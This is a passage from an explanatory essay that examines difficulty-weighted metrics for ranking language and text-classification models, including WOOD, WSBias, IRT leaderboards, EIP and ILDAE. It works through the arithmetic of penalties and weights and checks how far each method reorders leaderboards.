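| WSBias, Algorithm 2 | 7 of 10 | 6 | 0.73 | 11–40% |
| WOOD | 9 of 10 | 8 | 0.64 | 15% |
| WMProb | 6 of 10 | 3 | 0.87 | 5–16% |

The number of models that changed place overstates how much the rankings changed. Under WOOD, nine of the ten models moved, but 37 of the 45 pairs of models kept their relative order. Under WMProb, six models moved because three pairs of adjacent models swapped places.

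The changes at the top are more striking. RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy, but it came fifth under the first WSBias algorithm, third under the second and fourth under WOOD. BERT-base came first all three times. Mishra and Arunkumar also report that W2V-CNN, the phrase-spotting network built on word2vec, beat the transformers on WOOD overall, and they conclude that it generalises best to unfamiliar data. W2V-CNN leads in an appendix column headed "overall score", but with seven groups it comes second to BERT-base.

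On SST-2, where the test reviews resemble the training reviews, scores fell less and fewer models changed rank. The second WSBias algorithm swapped only the bottom two models.

Mishra and Arunkumar conclude from the results that accuracy does not rank the models properly. They also conclude that accuracy overstates what the models can do, and that the weighted metrics' lower scores correct this.

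### How much of the fall comes from the penalty

The second conclusion does not follow, because the penalty lowers scores whether or not the reviews differ in difficulty. When the reward is 1 and the penalty -1, the score is the weighted share of right answers minus the weighted share of wrong ones. The two shares add up to 1, so:

score = 2 × weighted accuracy - 1

With equal weights, a model with an accuracy of 85% scores 70%. It has lost 15 points before difficulty has played any part. More generally, if a wrong answer costs r times what a right one earns, the score is (1 + r) × weighted accuracy - r. The paper's five combinations of reward and penalty give this model very different scores:

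| Combination | Right answer | Wrong answer | Score at 85% accuracy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +1 | 0 | 85% |
| Reward larger than penalty | +1 | -0.5 | 77.5% |
| Reward equal to penalty | +1 | -1 | 70% |
| Penalty larger than reward | +0.5 | -1 | 55% |
| Penalty only | 0 | -1 | undefined |

The last score is undefined because the formula divides by the sum of the rewards, which is zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead would give -15%.

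None of these choices can change the order of the models as long as r is the same for every item, because the score then always rises with weighted accuracy. The appendix to the 2021 paper reports the same rankings for all weighting schemes. For combinations that differ only in reward and penalty, this agreement is mathematically guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the results are robust. Agreement between linear, logarithmic and squared weights would be evidence of robustness.

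Comparing models X and Y can separate the two effects. As before, X gets 76 of the 80 easy items and 2 of the 20 hard ones right, while Y gets 64 easy items and 10 hard ones right.

| Scoring | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 74% | X by 4 points |
| Penalty of -1, equal weights | 56% | 48% | X by 8 points |
| Hard items double, no penalty | 66.7% | 70% | Y by 3.3 points |
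| Hard items double, penalty of -1 | 33.3% | 40% | Y by 6.7 points |

The penalty alone doubles X's lead, and only the weights put Y in front. The whole fall from accuracy to the final score is:

fall = error rate + 2 × (accuracy - weighted accuracy)

X falls by 44.7 points. Its error rate accounts for 22 of those points. The weights account for the other 22.7, because the penalty doubles their 11.3-point effect. Y falls by 34 points, 26 from its error rate and only 8 from the weights.

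To apply this to the film reviews, we need the models' accuracy on IMDb. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same ten kinds of model on SST-2 and found accuracies on IMDb from 73.9% for bag-of-words to 92.8% for RoBERTa-large, averaging about 82%. If the models in the re-scoring experiment were similar, the penalty alone would have lowered their scores by about 18 points on average. The reported fall under WOOD was only 15%, so weighting unfamiliar reviews more heavily would have raised the average score slightly, whether the 15% means points or a share of the original score. Such a rise would fit poorly with the claim that accuracy hides failures on unfamiliar text.

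The penalty alone cannot account for the falls under the first WSBias algorithm. A model with an accuracy of 92.8% loses 7.2 points to the penalty, but the smallest reported fall was 25%. If that means 25 points, the model's weighted accuracy before the penalty would be about 84%, so it did worse on reviews that the simple classifiers also got wrong. The fall helps show where the models fail, but, as with X's 78%, it does not show that 92.8% was too high.

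Mishra and Arunkumar observed that WSBias lowered the transformers' scores least and the word-averaging models' scores most. They inferred that the simpler models rely too heavily on spurious cues. But a penalty with equal weights produces the same pattern, taking 7.2 points from RoBERTa-large and 26.1 from bag-of-words, and even random weights would make the weaker models look "inflated".

A penalty of this kind makes sense for a different reason. Someone who labels a balanced set of reviews by tossing a coin gets about 50% right, and a score of 2 × accuracy - 1 turns this into zero. The 70% in the example then means that the model is 70% of the way from guessing to perfection. This scale is useful, but a score of 70% on it describes the same performance as 85% accuracy. A penalty is also useful when models may decline to answer, as in some current public indices, because declining then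 scores better than answering wrongly, but the ten classifiers did not have that option.

The penalty doubles every gap between models, so a wider spread of scores is not evidence of a better metric either. In *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks*, Etzine (2025) proposed a metric for language models that weights items by the reasoning and knowledge they require. Its scores ranged over 46%, compared with 17% for exact matching. Stretching a scale widens both the gaps between models and the chance error in each score, so the metric would separate models better only if the spread grew by more than the error.

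### How stable the new order is

The penalty cannot explain the changes in ranking, so the first conclusion, that accuracy puts the models in the wrong order, needs separate evidence. One test is whether the new order survives small changes in the method. For WOOD on IMDb, the appendix to the 2021 paper gives the order for each number of equal groups:

| Number of groups | Models that changed place | Rank of RoBERTa-large | Rank of W2V-CNN |
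|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accuracy) | – | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

WOOD only swaps the ranks of BERT-base and BERT-large when there are two groups, but with seven the most accurate model drops to fourth. Adding groups also makes the weights steeper in the basic scheme, because the hardest group counts twice as much as the easiest when there are two groups and seven times as much when there are seven. The data give no basis for choosing between these numbers, so the developers of W2V-CNN and RoBERTa-large could each find a defensible number of groups that favours their own model.

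WSBias depends on the method in a different way. With groups, eight models changed place under Algorithm 1, but with the continuous weights 1/B, which use the predictability scores directly, the IMDb ranking was the same as the accuracy ranking under both algorithms.

For grouped WSBias, the appendix ranks all ten models in the same order on SST-2 as on IMDb, under Algorithm 1 and again under Algorithm 2, although the models' accuracy rankings differ between the two datasets. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and a copying error between the two tables seems at least as likely. If the IMDb columns hold the SST-2 rankings, some of the changes attributed to weighting are only differences between the datasets.

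Neither paper reports error bars or repeats the training, so there is no direct way to tell how many changes are due to chance. A comparison with the experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues gives a rough idea. Plain accuracy ranked the ten models differently there, with four pairs reversed on IMDb and seven on SST-2. On SST-2, RoBERTa-large came first at 95.6%, followed by BERT-large and BERT-base, while the later experiment ranked these three in the opposite order. Training details may explain this. But if training the same kinds of model again reverses four pairs on IMDb, it is hard to conclude much from the three that WMProb reversed or the six that the second WSBias algorithm reversed.

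Results for single reviews vary even more than overall accuracy does. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models repeatedly with different random starting points. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two versions of BERT-base had accuracies 0.1 points apart but gave different answers to 8% of the items. This noise especially affects comparisons between groups, since each group here holds only a seventh of the reviews.

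The arithmetic also casts doubt on the claim about W2V-CNN, which reportedly beat the transformers in five of the seven WOOD groups. The groups are equal in size, so overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, and the transformers must have made up the whole difference in the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 92.8% on IMDb and W2V-CNN 81.0%, a gap of 11.8 points. To lead by that much here, RoBERTa-large would have to win the remaining two groups by more than 41 points on average. The gap in the re-scoring experiment was probably much smaller, in which case the models were close to begin with and a change in their order is less informative.

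Above all, Mishra and Arunkumar have no outside check that the new order is better. They show that the rankings differ and assume the weighted one is right. To check this, they would need a result that neither score used, such as performance on other datasets.

### Easy for which model?

The most surprising result is that transformers did badly on "easy" reviews. Under the first WSBias algorithm with seven groups, only RoBERTa-large scored above zero on the easiest group, and then only slightly. When rewards and penalties are equal, a score above zero means that more than half the answers were right, so the two BERT models apparently did no better than chance on the reviews that were easiest for simple classifiers. Mishra and Arunkumar suggest that the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, but they did not test this.

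The figures are hard to reconcile with the models' overall accuracy. If RoBERTa-large got 92.8% of the reviews right but only about half of the easiest seventh, it must have been almost perfect on the others, including the hardest. According to the paper, the models also differed most in the first three groups and were nearly identical in the last two. Both observations would make more sense if the groups were in the reverse order, with the hardest reviews first and the ones that every model can solve last.

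Zhong and colleagues found that larger models fail some items that smaller ones get right, but these are a small share of the total. On SST-2, BERT-large did worse than the much smaller BERT-mini on at least 2% of the items and better on at least 5.7%. Some of the items where BERT-large did worse had wrong or unclear labels. One of the researchers checked a sample without knowing which group each item came from, and judged the label clearly correct for 55% of the items where the larger model did worse, compared with 88% of the others.

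Another problem is that Algorithm 1 uses RoBERTa's features to define "easy", and a version of RoBERTa is among the models it ranks. The algorithm builds on AFLite, which makes a dataset harder by repeatedly removing the items that simple classifiers can predict from a chosen model's features. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite on four datasets with the features of 18 models in turn, and then ranked the same 18 models on the remaining items.

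Phang and colleagues found that the ranking depended heavily on which model supplied the features. Almost every model fell several places when the features came from its own base model, and none rose. This bias would produce a drop like RoBERTa-large's from first to fifth under Algorithm 1, so that drop may reflect the scoring method more than the model's ability. WSBias gives predictable items less weight, whereas AFLite removes them, so the effect should be weaker under WSBias but in the same direction. Phang and colleagues suggest combining features from several models, which might make the rankings more stable.

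On the two datasets that had several people's labels for each item, the items that survived AFLite were also the ones people disagreed on most. Some of these items may be truly hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, and WSBias can give them up to seven times the weight of easy items.

The predictability score may not even track difficulty on these film reviews. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) used the same ten models and two datasets, but deliberately reversed some of the training labels. They expected reviews with reversed labels to get low predictability scores, since a classifier that recognises a favourable review will not predict the label "unfavourable". When they reversed 10% of the labels, there were about 10 reversed reviews for every 100 correct ones at almost every level of predictability. The score therefore failed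 to distinguish wrong labels from right ones, although wrong labels should have been among the easier things to detect.

### The customisation tool and its user study

Mishra and Arunkumar recommended publishing weighted scores alongside accuracy, rather than replacing accuracy everywhere with one weighted ranking. They also built a prototype that lets users make their own leaderboard by picking a metric, the number of groups, and the weights and penalties. The tool plots every review as a dot, placed by its difficulty and sized by whether the model got it right, and shows each model's results by group along with the new ranking.

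Five software testers, each with at least six years of experience, reviewed an early version of the tool. The researchers then recruited 32 developers and testing managers from nine companies, in fields ranging from voice assistants and manufacturing to robotic surgery. The participants heard the reasoning behind the three metrics, tried the tool and filled in an online form. On average, they estimated that the tool would cut pre-release development and testing effort by 41% compared with picking models from an ordinary leaderboard.

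The effort figures come from participants' ratings, not from measurements. The form in the appendix asks participants to rate resources such as staff, time and computing power, mostly on scales from 1 to 10, once for the conventional method and once for work "with customization via our tool". Moving from 8 to 5 on a scale from "extremely short time" to "extremely long time" lowers the rating by 37.5%, but doesn't mean that the participant expects the work to take 37.5% less time. The same people gave both ratings, soon after the tool's makers had explained its advantages, and no comparison group used a different tool. Those conditions tend to inflate the estimated savings.

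Self-reports like these can show that practitioners find a tool appealing and what they like about it. One participant attributed the saving to knowing "exactly where the model fails", and others liked comparing models' strengths and weaknesses or testing scenarios without writing new test cases. These benefits come from seeing results for separate groups of items, which doesn't require weights. The study therefore gives some support to breaking scores down by difficulty, but it did not examine whether the weighted rankings led anyone to a better model. To find out, the researchers could have had some teams choose a model by accuracy and others by a weighted score, then compared how well the chosen models worked in their products.

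## Difficulty inferred from which models fail

WOOD and WSBias estimate a review's difficulty from its text. Other methods use only the response table, which records which models answered each item correctly. The simplest counts failures, so an item that 25 of 30 models fail is rated harder than one that 5 fail.

Counting how many models fail an item treats all failures alike, although a strong model's failure may be better evidence that the item is hard than a weak model's. But models count as strong partly because they solve hard items, so estimates of ability and difficulty depend on each other. More elaborate methods estimate both together, adjusting them until they fit the table of results.

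### An IRT leaderboard for reading comprehension

Rodriguez and colleagues built a leaderboard of this kind for SQuAD 2.0, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions the passages do not answer. They had the answers of 161 systems to 11,873 public development questions, and 115 of those systems had also been run on the hidden test. Their Bayesian IRT model starts with a broad range of plausible values for each system's ability and each item's properties, then narrows these ranges to the values that best explain the answers. When they held back a tenth of the answers to check the model, it predicted them better than a regression that could use the wording of the questions.

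To measure how reliably each scoring rule ranked the systems, they drew two separate sets of development questions at each sample size, ranked the systems on both, and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. IRT rankings agreed with each other better than accuracy rankings did, and the advantage was largest for small sets. The same pattern appeared when they compared rankings from small development samples with rankings from the full test set.

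IRT's advantage over accuracy disappears when all the questions are used. The rank correlation (tau) between the development and test rankings was 0.953 for accuracy and 0.950 for IRT ability. Rodriguez and colleagues still call the IRT rankings modestly more reliable, but their data support this only for small tests. Tau between accuracy and IRT ability on the development questions was 0.954, so changing the scoring rule altered the order about as much as changing the questions did.

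Because labelling answers is expensive, the researchers also compared ways of choosing which questions to label first. When they could label only a few, choosing the questions with the highest discrimination gave a better ranking than choosing at random, while choosing the hardest questions gave a worse one. This experiment bears more directly on difficulty weighting, because testing only the hardest questions is the extreme case of giving them more weight.

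### Using the table to find faulty items

The response table can also help find mistakes in the test. Negative discrimination, which means that stronger systems are less likely than weaker ones to get an item right, suggests that the item is faulty. The SQuAD question with the lowest discrimination is "Why did the demand for rentals decrease?" The passage reports a fall in the number of good rental homes, not in demand for them. About 47% of the systems still gave the official answer, "demand for higher quality housing".

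Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions, ten from each of six groups, such as the hardest, the easiest and those with the most negative discrimination. Questions with negative discrimination, and those where the IRT model had predicted answers poorly, had much higher rates of error. The three judges often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.344 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The check therefore supports using IRT to choose which questions to inspect, but not using it to delete questions automatically.

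The IRT model's estimates don't reveal every faulty question. One question asks what reform followed the Nice Treaty, and the official answer is a 16-word phrase. Only one of the 161 systems reproduced it exactly, although the systems' answers shared about half their words with it on average. The model gave this question high difficulty, positive discrimination and almost perfect feasibility, so its estimates give no sign of a problem. A score that rewards difficulty would give the question a large weight, mainly because of where an annotator decided to end the answer.

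### IRT leaderboards for language models

IRT has since spread to tests of language models, including tests by the US government. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used an approach inspired by IRT to compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance to 75%. CAISI also used IRT in its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

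*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two models that each solved 83.3% of the items but received different IRT ability estimates because they had solved different ones. The paper's explanation is that success on a hard item is strong evidence of ability, while success on an easy one is expected. This is incomplete, because with equal totals the model that solved more hard items also failed more easy ones. If both models answered the same items, their estimates can differ only because the items differ in discrimination or in how easily a model can guess the answer.

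The most detailed comparison with accuracy scores comes from Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted two-parameter IRT models to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then scored six other models at many points during training, for a total of 2,802 combinations of benchmark and training stage. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, works like an adaptive exam. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability, then picks the item that gives the most information about a model of that ability.

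To separate the effect of scoring from the effect of choosing items, they also calculated IRT abilities from random items. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its accuracy rank on another benchmark of the same skill, and how much its score fluctuated as training went on. Lower numbers are better for both:

| Measure | Items per benchmark | Accuracy, random items | IRT ability, random items | IRT ability, chosen items |
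|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation during training | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation during training | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

IRT scoring predicted ranks much better than accuracy did with 10 items, but only slightly better with 500. With 500 random items it did not reduce the fluctuation, whereas choosing the items instead of sampling them at random halved it. These gains are not evidence for difficulty weights, because when models answer the same items, the two-parameter model weights each item by its discrimination. Difficulty matters when models answer different items, because the score must then account for how hard each model's items were.

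Fluid Benchmarking also avoids many faulty items, since mislabelled ones tend to be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones. On MMLU, random sets of 100 items contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled items, compared with 0.01 in sets chosen by Fluid Benchmarking.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks with a method called PSN-IRT. One neural network estimates each model's ability, and another estimates each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and feasibility. The estimated difficulty of even the hardest items rarely exceeded 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had estimated abilities above 3.0. If those estimates are right, giving the hardest items extra weight would do little to separate the top models, because the benchmarks have too few items at their level.

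They then chose the 1,000 most informative items and compared the resulting ranking with one from two websites where people vote on models' answers. Among the seven strong models, tau between the two rankings was 0.90, compared with 0.24 when they used all the items. This means the rankings disagreed on one of the 21 pairs of models instead of eight. With some weaker models included, tau rose only from 0.64 to 0.69, a difference of one pair in 45. The result for the strong models is promising, but it rests on only seven models, and voters may reward qualities that the benchmarks do not test.

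Zhou and colleagues also had only 12 models, so they estimated four properties of each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that item estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large groups of people. It suggests using the probability a model gives to the correct option, which carries more information than whether its answer was right or wrong.

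Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, added margins of error to PSN-IRT and found that only 2 of the 66 pairs among 12 models differed with at least 95% confidence. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because accuracy on the study's 29,309 items has a standard error of at most 0.3 percentage points and the models range from the small Gemma-2B to DeepSeek-V3. The result may reflect his approximation more than any real similarity between the models.

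He also tested whether informative items reproduce the ranking from the full set. With 1,000 items chosen by the original criterion, tau between accuracy on the subset and the full IRT ranking was 0.69. An improved criterion raised it to 0.87, and random items gave 0.89. A random sample naturally resembles the full set, so this result does not refute the comparison with human votes. It shows that a ranking can move closer to one reference and further from another.

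### How EIP passes credit back and forth

Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP), which Zhang and colleagues originally called RankLLM, uses an idea from PageRank instead of IRT's probability curves. PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages, gives more weight to links from important pages. In EIP, items pass credit to the models that solve them, and models pass difficulty to the items they fail.

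Take three models and four items, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Each model has 6 points, split equally among the items it failed. Model A failed only item 4, so all 6 of its points go to that item. Model B failed only item 2, which gets 6 points, and model C failed items 1, 3 and 4, which get 2 points each. The first difficulty scores for items 1 to 4 are therefore 2, 6, 2 and 8.

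The models that solved an item then share its points equally. A gets 1 point from item 1, 3 from item 2 and 1 from item 3, for a total of 5. B gets 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, including all 8 points from item 4, which no other model solved. C gets 3 points from item 2. In the next round, B's failure on item 2 adds 10 points to that item's difficulty instead of 6.

The process repeats until the scores stop changing. At every transfer, EIP sets aside 15% of the points and shares them equally among all the recipients, which guarantees that the scores settle. The final scores are 5.7 for A, 8.2 for B and 4.1 for C. The items' final scores are 1.8, 7.6, 1.8 and 6.7.

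B finishes ahead of A although both solved three items. EIP is a form of weighted accuracy because, apart from the equal shares, a model's score is the sum of fixed credits for the items it solved. An item's credit is its difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it. Item 4 is worth about seven times as much as item 1, partly because it is harder and partly because only B solved it.

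EIP rates item 2 as the hardest, even though only one model failed it and two failed item 4. B has the highest score and failed only item 2, so all the difficulty it passes on goes to that item. Yet C, the weakest model, solved item 2 and earns about three-quarters of its points from it. In a larger table, an IRT model that allows negative discrimination might flag such an item as faulty.

The same thing happens in the real data. On one question that 15 of Zhang and colleagues' 30 models failed, GPT-4o's failure supplied 32.7% of the question's difficulty, about 25 times as much as Llama-3.2-1B's failure. Weighting failures this way protects the scores from an influx of weak models, but a question with a wrong official answer will look very hard if the best models are marked wrong on it.

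EIP is also fast. On the full table of 30 models and 35,550 questions, it finished in nine rounds and about a twentieth of a second on an ordinary processor, while the one-parameter IRT model took half an hour.

### How far the ranking moved

The size of the change from accuracy is slightly uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give a Kendall's tau of 0.849 in the main text and 0.876 in the appendix. If the appendix is right, 27 of the 435 pairs of models changed order, not 33. The appendix also reports that models moved 1.6 places on average and four at most, and that six did not move. The movement was smallest at the top:

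| Rank by accuracy | Average shift | Largest shift | Kendall's tau within the group | Pairs reversed (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.867 | 3 |
| 11–20 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.733 | 6 |
| 21–30 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.467 | 12 |

The paper attributes the larger shifts among weak models to their different results on hard questions. But weak models solve few of those, so a handful of successes can change their rank a lot. For a buyer choosing among the leaders, EIP and accuracy rank the models in nearly the same order.

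The effect can be large. Qwen2-0.5B has an accuracy of only 20.2%, but its EIP score is 31.2, on a scale where the best model gets 100. This puts it above the more accurate DeepSeek-Chat-Lite and just below Mistral-7B, which solved about 34% of the questions and scores 31.9. Llama-3.2-3B has a slightly higher accuracy than Qwen2-0.5B, at 21.0%, but scores 23.9.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to hard questions, reporting that Qwen2-0.5B solved 5.5% of them and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite 2.4%. But the chart these figures come from shows how each model's correct answers divide by difficulty, so they may instead be percentages of each model's correct answers. If so, Qwen2-0.5B solved about 395 hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite about 260, a much smaller lead than the percentages suggest.

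Lucky guesses are one possible cause. At least 64% of the questions come from multiple-choice tests, and EIP gives a model all the credit for a question that no other model solved. A model that guesses at random is right as often on hard questions as on easy ones with the same number of options, so hard questions should make up an unusually large share of its correct answers. Results for the Llama family fit this pattern. Hard questions made up 15.6% of correct answers for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved only 10.2% of all questions, but 11.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 51.2%.

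Qwen2-0.5B might instead have a real strength in some subject, or DeepSeek-Chat-Lite might lose marks on hard questions by giving answers in the wrong format. The researchers could test the guessing explanation by reshuffling the answer options and repeating the question several times, since a model that was guessing would rarely be right every time.

In the paper's example from the top of the table, GPT-4o has the higher accuracy but Gemini-1.5-Pro has the higher EIP score. According to the main text, Gemini-1.5-Pro answered 5% more medium and hard questions. According to the appendix, it did 0.6% better on hard questions but answered 2.9% fewer medium ones. These accounts disagree about the medium questions, so it is also unclear why Gemini-1.5-Pro has the higher EIP score. All the models date from 2024, and GPT-4o already solved about 79% of the questions, so the results give little idea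 of how EIP would rank today's leading models.

### Agreement with human judges

To test whether EIP's difficulty scores make sense, Zhang and colleagues showed 20 people 70 pairs of questions, each pair from a single subject, and asked which question in each pair was harder. Two of the judges had co-written the paper and the other 18 were students. They could skip specialist questions they did not feel able to judge, and they did not know how the models or the other judges had answered.

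| Method | Agreement with the judges' consensus | Pairs (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| EIP | 90.0% | 63 |
| Number of models that failed | 62.9% | 44 |
| Three-dimensional IRT | 52.9% | 37 |
| Two-parameter IRT | 51.4% | 36 |
| One-parameter IRT | 50.0% | 35 |

The result for one-parameter IRT (the Rasch model) is suspicious. Because every model answered every question, its estimate of a question's difficulty depends only on how many models solved it. One-parameter IRT and failure counts should therefore put the questions in the same order, yet they differ by nine pairs. The mild penalty used to keep the IRT estimates moderate does not change that order. Ties could explain part of the gap, since questions with the same number of failures can only be ordered by an arbitrary rule. The fitting program may also have stopped too early, or its limits on extreme values may have created more ties. Whatever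 the reason, the 50% is weak evidence about IRT as a method.

EIP's lead over failure counts is also surprisingly large. EIP's difficulty score is a count of failures that gives more weight to those by strong models. Wilks showed that changing the weights in a sum like this usually has little effect on the resulting order. Yet EIP matched the consensus on 19 more of the 70 pairs than failure counts did, so the two methods must have disagreed, or the counts must have tied, on at least 27% of the pairs. That could happen if strong models' failures match human judgement much better than other models' failures do, or if the 70 pairs were unusually close calls. A larger random sample of pairs would help to decide between these explanations.

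The judges' consensus agreed with EIP 90% of the time, but individual judges agreed with it far less often. The paper lists results for ten of them, ranging from 37% to 74% and averaging 63%. A majority vote can be much more consistent than its members because their errors partly cancel, so 90% is possible. But when judges disagree this much, many votes must have been close, so the 90% depends partly on how the researchers resolved near-ties. Still, 18 of the 20 judges agreed with EIP more often than with failure counts, which is better evidence for EIP than the 90% alone.

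Even perfect agreement would show only that EIP finds the questions that people consider hard. It would not show that a model deserves extra credit for solving them. In the test on Indian financial regulation, the questions that people considered hard were not always the ones that models failed.

### A simulation with the answer built in

Zhang and colleagues also invented five models and 100 questions, of which 70 were easy, 21 medium and 9 hard. They fixed the "true" order of the models in advance as M1, M2, M4, M5, M3.

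| Model | Easy, medium and hard questions solved | Accuracy | True rank, as set by the researchers | EIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 70, 10, 5 | 85% | 1 | 100.0 |
| M2 | 70, 11, 4 | 85% | 2 | 95.5 |
| M3 | 47, 13, 0 | 60% | 5 | 56.9 |
| M4 | 46, 15, 0 | 61% | 3 | 59.9 |
| M5 | 47, 14, 0 | 61% | 4 | 58.2 |

EIP was the only method to reproduce this order, but the researchers had set the order by assuming that a hard question counts for more than a medium one, which is what the simulation is supposed to test. M1 ranks above M2 only because it solved one more hard question and one fewer medium question. Accuracy and one-parameter IRT tied M1 with M2 and M4 with M5. Those ties are correct under the Rasch model and sensible in practice, since a difference of one question in each direction could easily be luck.

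The three-dimensional IRT model did much worse, putting M4 first and M2 last. This may be because the researchers combined each AI model's three abilities into one score by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. A large negative ability therefore raised the score as much as an equally large positive one, so weak models could rank first.

A fairer simulation would generate answers from models of known ability, include guesses and faulty questions, and compare how often each method ranked the models in the correct order.

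### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

All these methods measure difficulty for a particular pool of models. In the small example, B leads A only because C is in the pool. Without C, every remaining model solves items 1 and 3, so EIP drops them. Of the items left, A solves only item 2 and B only item 4, and the two models tie even though neither has changed an answer. Under accuracy, a third model cannot affect how two others compare.

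Rankings from larger pools are more stable. Zhang and colleagues removed 15 of their 30 models at random and repeated this 50 times. On average, the new rankings had a rank correlation with the originals of 0.993 for the remaining models and 0.938 for the questions. Adding two copies of each of the ten weakest models left the top 20 unchanged and moved the others by at most two places.

Each of those tests kept either the mix of models or the strong models mostly unchanged. The results change more when the pool contains only one kind of model. Difficulties estimated from the proprietary models alone had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those estimated from all 30 models. When the pool contained only the largest models, 58% of the questions were too easy to tell the models apart. Over 30% of the questions were impossible for the small models, and over 30% were impossible for the medium-sized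 models. Agreement with the human consensus fell from 90% for the mixed pool to between 39% and 64% for pools of similarly sized models.

IRT has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues added four weak models to their pool because strong models alone would have solved most items and revealed little about those items. Their item estimates stayed similar when they removed some items, but that does not show whether the estimates would stay similar with different models.

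Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of their 102 models solved all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty, though some may be far harder than others and some may have no correct answer recorded. A new model that outperforms the whole pool soon reaches these items, and the IRT model does not distinguish which of them deserve more credit. They recommend refitting the IRT model regularly with newer models. Each refit changes the estimated difficulty of old items, so organisers must also re-score older models to keep the leaderboard comparable over time.

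## Tests of whether weighted scores predict results on other data

Weighting can change a ranking without improving it, and the film-review experiments had no outside check on which order was right. Predicting results on other data could provide that check. If giving hard items more weight reveals capability that accuracy misses, a model's weighted score on one dataset should predict its results on another better than its accuracy does.

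How well a weighted score predicts results on a second dataset can depend on how many of that dataset's questions are hard. Model Y does better than model X where half the questions are hard, but worse where only 5% are, so a score that ranks Y first predicts only the first result. If weighted scores predict results better than plain accuracy only on harder data, the weights may simply have made the old test's mix of questions more like the new one's. To be evidence of general capability, they would also have to predict better on new data that are no harder than the old.

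### Predicting results on other sentence pairs

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) ran a direct test of this kind in *ILDAE* (instance-level difficulty analysis of evaluation data). WOOD, which Mishra had also worked on, measured a film review's difficulty by its resemblance to the training text. ILDAE instead measures how hard an item is for a model to learn.

The researchers trained RoBERTa-large in 12 ways. Seven runs used between 5% and 100% of the training examples, and the other five used data in which the researchers had corrupted the answers to between 2% and 25% of the examples. They saved a copy of the model after each of ten passes through the data and recorded the probability that each of the 120 copies assigned to the correct answer for each test item. An item's difficulty is 1 minus the average of those 120 probabilities, so an item counts as easy if RoBERTa gets it right after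 little training or despite many corrupted answers.

Across 23 datasets, the average accuracy of 27 other models generally fell as these difficulty scores rose. RoBERTa was not among the 27, so this result avoids the most obvious form of the bias that Phang and colleagues found when the same model is used to select the items and then evaluated on them.

The weight of an item with difficulty d, on a test of N items, is:

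weight = (1 + μ × d) / (N + μ × sum of all difficulties)

The weights add up to 1, and the parameter μ sets how strongly an item's difficulty affects its weight. When μ is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy. No item can count more than 1 + μ times as much as another.

Suppose that in the test that models X and Y took, each easy item has a difficulty of 0.1 and each hard one 0.8. The difficulties then add up to 24. With μ = 1, a hard item has a weight of 1.8/124, or 0.0145, and an easy one 1.1/124, or 0.0089. Other values of μ give different results:

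| μ | Weight of a hard item relative to an easy one | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 78% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 50.0% | 64.1% |

The two models tie when μ is about 0.77, so whoever sets μ decides which one wins.

To test prediction, Varshney and colleagues trained the 27 models on SNLI, the set of sentence pairs in which Gururangan and colleagues had found spurious cues. They scored the models on SNLI by accuracy and by weighted accuracy, then compared both rankings with the models' accuracy on three other datasets. MNLI uses the same task with a wider range of texts, and DNLI's sentences come from dialogue. HANS is designed to detect models that label the second sentence as implied by the first whenever it reuses words from the first. For example, "The nurse beside the driver laughed" does not imply "The driver laughed".

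On average, Kendall's tau with the results on the other datasets was 5.2% higher for weighted accuracy than for plain accuracy. Most of the gain came from HANS.

### How much the 5.2% is worth

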